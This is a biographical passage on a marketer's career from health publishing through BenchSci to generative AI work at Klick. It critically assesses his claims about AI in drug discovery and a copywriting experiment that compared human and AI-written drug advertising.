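Smith was still editing Betterhumans when he joined Elsevier Interactive Solutions, a digital healthcare marketing agency within the scientific publisher Elsevier, in August 2005. He started by writing and editing copy for online campaigns, and within six months he was leading the content team. Part of that job was finding uses for Elsevier's digital content in clients' marketing. As associate creative director in 2007, he led the creative strategy for the Canadian test launch of an acne treatment. He also planned the content for a service, run with the web portal Sympatico/MSN, that matched health advertisements to the page a reader was viewing. The work drew on much the same skills as the magazine, but the agency's clients, including the drug companies Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, now paid for the writing and decided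 its purpose.

In July 2007 he left to found Commune Media, the agency that reportedly owned Betterhumans until its sale. Commune did lead generation (finding likely customers and getting their contact details) and content marketing (publishing useful material in the hope that readers will become buyers). Smith lists more than 20 corporate clients, including Enbridge Gas Distribution, Rogers Communications and Bullfrog Power. He also acted as marketing director for INTERxVENT Canada, a workplace health start-up, and taught interactive writing part-time at Centennial College in the autumn of 2010.

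Right Spot Media, a global advertising network, bought Commune in January 2011 and made Smith its vice-president for digital strategy. According to Smith, the network displayed more than two billion advertisements a month. He led strategy for the agency side of the business and planned a publishing platform, custom publications and online communities.

In August 2012 he joined Klick, a Toronto agency that markets medicines for drug companies. As a digital strategist, he planned the American online marketing for a stomach and bowel drug with several approved uses. He became a vice-president in 2014 and led the digital strategy for two American launches, an antidepressant and a biologic (a medicine made with living cells) for inflammatory bowel disease. He also worked on ways to measure whether marketing had paid for itself. By 2017 he was a senior vice-president who helped lead more than 100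 people and directly managed 11 strategists. Most of this comes from his own profile on Stackforce, which gives no results for the campaigns.

### What BenchSci's software did

Smith left Klick in September 2017 for BenchSci, a Toronto start-up that used machine learning to help laboratory scientists plan experiments. Liran Belenzon, Thomas Leung and Elvis Wianda had founded it two years earlier, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T drug discovery startup BenchSci ‘changing the tech world’* (2022). Smith's profile lists him as chief marketing officer for the next five years, but this is probably a simplification, because a biography from October 2018 lists him as chief growth officer.

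BenchSci's first product helped scientists choose antibodies. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular target, so researchers can use one to check whether a tissue sample contains a certain protein. Suppliers may sell many antibodies for the same protein, and one that works well in one kind of test or tissue can fail in another. A careful researcher therefore looks for a published experiment like the one she is planning and checks which antibody it used. With an ordinary keyword search, she may have to open many papers to find one.

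BenchSci's software read the papers and extracted how scientists had used each product. A researcher could enter a protein and narrow the results by technique, organism, tissue and 13 other criteria. The results listed antibodies alongside published figures that showed them in use. The company said this was up to 24 times faster than searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers. That was a best case, but the tool addressed a real chore and was free for academic researchers.

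By 2021 the company had a much larger aim. Smith discussed it in a podcast interview, Chartable's *BenchSci wants to bring new medicine to patients 50% faster* (dated 13 September by Amazon Music, 2021). According to the host's summary, about 80% of the experiments that drug companies do before testing a drug in people are unnecessary. BenchSci wanted to help scientists run fewer, more successful experiments, and so bring new medicines to patients 50% faster by 2025. It was not trying to find new drug targets, design drugs or improve clinical trials.

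That goal is hard to reconcile with such a narrow role. Clinical trials and official approval take years, so a company that dropped most of its laboratory experiments would save only part of the total. A drug whose laboratory work began in 2021 would also normally still have been in trials in 2025, too early to check the result. The summary gives no source for the 80% either.

It also misstates the industry's problem, describing "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards) as a doubling in the cost of a new drug every 18 months. The researchers who named the law in 2012 found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years, a sixth of that speed. The mistake may be the host's rather than Smith's.

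The company grew quickly while Smith ran its marketing. It had about 19 employees and a few hundred users when he joined. At the time of the interview, it had nearly 200 employees and more than 41,000 users, and its customers included 15 of the 20 largest drug companies. By December 2022, it employed 400 people and had raised nearly $100 million. Smith built the marketing department, which also handled events and the company's reputation as an employer, but these figures don't show how much he contributed to the growth.

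### The case for AI in drug discovery

In 2018 Smith went back to interviewing, as host of a podcast called *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. Podm8 (2018), a podcast directory, lists twelve episodes between May and August. BenchSci sponsored the podcast, and every episode description advertised the antibody search. Ten episodes featured people from companies. The other two were with Regina Barzilay, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, and Nick Lynch of the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that helps life-science organisations work together.

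Although the podcast was promotional, Smith kept some of a reporter's habits. One guest, Mostapha Benhenda, had written a controversial article criticising several laboratories that applied AI to drug discovery. Smith noted that some people accused Benhenda of advertising his own service, while others agreed with him and a few had acted on his criticisms. Another guest, Mauro Cozzi, ran a search engine for biomedical papers, a business similar to BenchSci's. When guests made large promises, Smith usually made clear that the claims were theirs. He wrote that Healx, a company looking for new uses for existing drugs, "claim" to bring treatments to patients 80% faster and 90% cheaper.

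The episode of 10 July is the closest link to his transhumanist years. In it he interviewed Kristen Fortney, whose company, BioAge Labs, studied ageing itself and not only the diseases that come with it. He wrote in the episode description that its work "might just help you live healthier, longer" (Moon FM, 2018). He had defended research into longer life against Leon Kass sixteen years earlier, and could now present it to drug researchers as an ordinary business without mentioning transhumanism.

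Smith was less guarded that October in *3Ds Powering AI in Drug Discovery* (2018), an article he wrote for the trade magazine Drug Development & Delivery with Belenzon, then BenchSci's chief executive. It is unclear who wrote which part, though the article relies on Smith's podcast and on his counts of 97 start-ups and 28 drug companies using AI. Smith and Belenzon reviewed the field's earlier disappointments, from the 1950s to IBM's chess computer, and concluded that this time the hype seemed justified. They argued that the companies most likely to succeed combined deep learning (the layered neural networks behind most of AI's recent progress), expert knowledge of a narrow medical field, and data that competitors did not have.

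Their main example was Healx. With about 20 people and a budget of $100,000, it had gone from starting a project to preparing a clinical trial in 15 months. The trial was for fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of learning disabilities. From this they concluded that researchers were already developing drugs "in months, not decades" and for hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of billions. But Healx was reusing existing drugs, which saves much of the early work, and it had not yet run the trial. The billions are the cost of bringing a new drug to approval, including the money spent on the many drugs that fail.

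Belenzon and Smith also noted that the number of papers published each year on AI and drugs had risen from 36 in 1997 to 552 in 2017. They called this a fifteenfold increase in a decade, but it took two decades, and a count of papers measures interest more than success. Their advice about expertise and data was sounder. They warned that founders without a healthcare background tend to underestimate the field's regulations, privacy rules and slow pace, and that no algorithm removes those obstacles. They also reported that all 30 venture capital firms BenchSci had met that year wanted the same three things, which shows what investors believed, though they may have been wrong.

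### From executive to engineer, and back to Klick

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Smith gave up his executive post at BenchSci to become an engineer in its research and development department. He says that recent progress in machine learning inspired him and that he wanted to pursue a passion for AI engineering. He already had programming experience from building the publishing software for Betterhumans. In his new role he prepared data, trained models, wrote prompts and built applications meant to speed up research at drug companies. The applications used large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

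He returned to Klick in January 2024 as executive vice-president for generative AI. Klick Health (2024) announced his appointment in June, along with 17 other senior appointments, and described the post as new, combining research and development with advice to clients. It also said that he had written for Forbes and the trade magazine PM360 and had lectured at the European Center of Pharmaceutical Medicine. Smith said he had returned because people across the agency saw the potential of generative AI and were "fearlessly embracing its possibilities" with a thoughtful strategy.

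According to his profile, he sets Klick's strategy for generative AI, builds prototypes and sits on the company's AI steering committee. He is the executive responsible for introducing ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies, and assesses businesses that Klick might buy or work with. He also represents Klick as a founding member of the OpenAI Champion Network. He therefore has a working relationship with a company whose products he assesses, which matters when reading what he writes about them.

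A May 2026 copy of the profile is headed "CEO", probably by mistake. It lists no post as chief executive and shows the generative AI job as Smith's current one. The Org also listed him in that job in late 2025, and Klick Health already had a chief executive, Lori Grant, when he returned. Stackforce uses software to infer some details about the people it lists, which may explain the heading. Public sources suggest that Smith still held the generative AI post in May 2026.

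### AI in marketing and at work

Two months into the job, Smith wrote in *Generative AI's Impact on Pharmaceutical Marketing* (2024) that the technology could produce entire marketing campaigns. He made his fullest statement the following January in *How AI Is Transforming Life Sciences Commercialization* (2025), written with Brian Fox, Klick's president. Citing an experiment with medical copywriting, they argued that the best results came from people and AI working together.

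Klick compared copy written by people, by AI alone, and by writers who used AI but had the final say. A team of medical, legal and regulatory reviewers judged the copy, as such teams do for most drug advertising, and a separate panel of health professionals rated it. Neither group knew how each piece had been written.

| Who wrote the copy | Passed review | Rating out of 6 | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|
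| People only | 89% | 5.65 | 420 |
| AI only | 20% | 5.75 | 101 |
| People using AI | 90% | 5.75 | 121 |

The important result is that writers with AI needed less than a third of the hours that unaided writers did. The other differences between the two groups are tiny, and we can't tell whether they mean anything without knowing how many texts were tested. Smith and Fox nevertheless wrote elsewhere in the paper that the mixed approach beat both others on approval and ratings, although its rating was the same as that of AI alone. They attributed the AI's poor approval rate partly to its inability to discuss objections with the reviewers. Even so, a technology that fails review four times out of five can't yet produce a whole drug campaign in any useful sense, despite what Smith had written ten months before.

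The paper recommends several other uses. Sales representatives can practise on a simulated doctor who asks awkward questions about side effects or cost. Marketers can test messages on thousands of simulated patients and physicians. Smith and Fox report that the simulated answers often agree with ordinary market research at least 75% of the time. They don't explain how they measured agreement, and a campaign could still go badly wrong where the answers differ, so they are right to add that simulations should not replace research on real people. Klick sells products for several of these uses, and the paper is partly an advertisement for them.

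Most of Smith's warnings concern mistakes in regulated advertising. Using a phrase such as "breakthrough therapy" can require a specific designation from the American drug regulator, and an invented picture of a patient can misrepresent life with a disease. AI can also produce more material than reviewers can handle. He wants software to catch problems early and people to stay accountable for the final decision. Smith takes no position in any of this work on AI risk, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or how governments should regulate AI.

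He and Fox gave at least as much attention to the danger of moving too slowly. They told drug companies that many of the barriers to using AI were self-imposed, and that sceptics risked falling behind. Smith had addressed his 2002 warning about inaction to the public, whereas this one was for companies that might lose business to faster rivals.

Smith and Fox expected work to shift towards agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. One agent might draft copy, another make the images and a third check compliance, while a human "orchestrator" supervised them all. They thought such agents would arrive in early 2025, and OpenAI released one, Operator, two days after the paper's date. "AI is good at tasks, but not yet at entire jobs," they wrote. They thought AI would take over a growing share of every role, leaving people to supervise, settle ambiguities and look after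 relationships, but they did not expect whole job functions to vanish overnight. They left open whether a company would need as many people for the remaining work.

They were more definite about their own business. They thought it unlikely that AI agents would replace agencies within ten years, and expected agencies that used agents well to displace those that did not. As agency executives writing for clients, they had a commercial interest in that prediction. They argued that no tool could yet make broadcast-quality material unaided, and that a good drug campaign needs several kinds of expertise at once. The first reason depended on the tools of January 2025, and both the tools and the agents have improved a great deal since.
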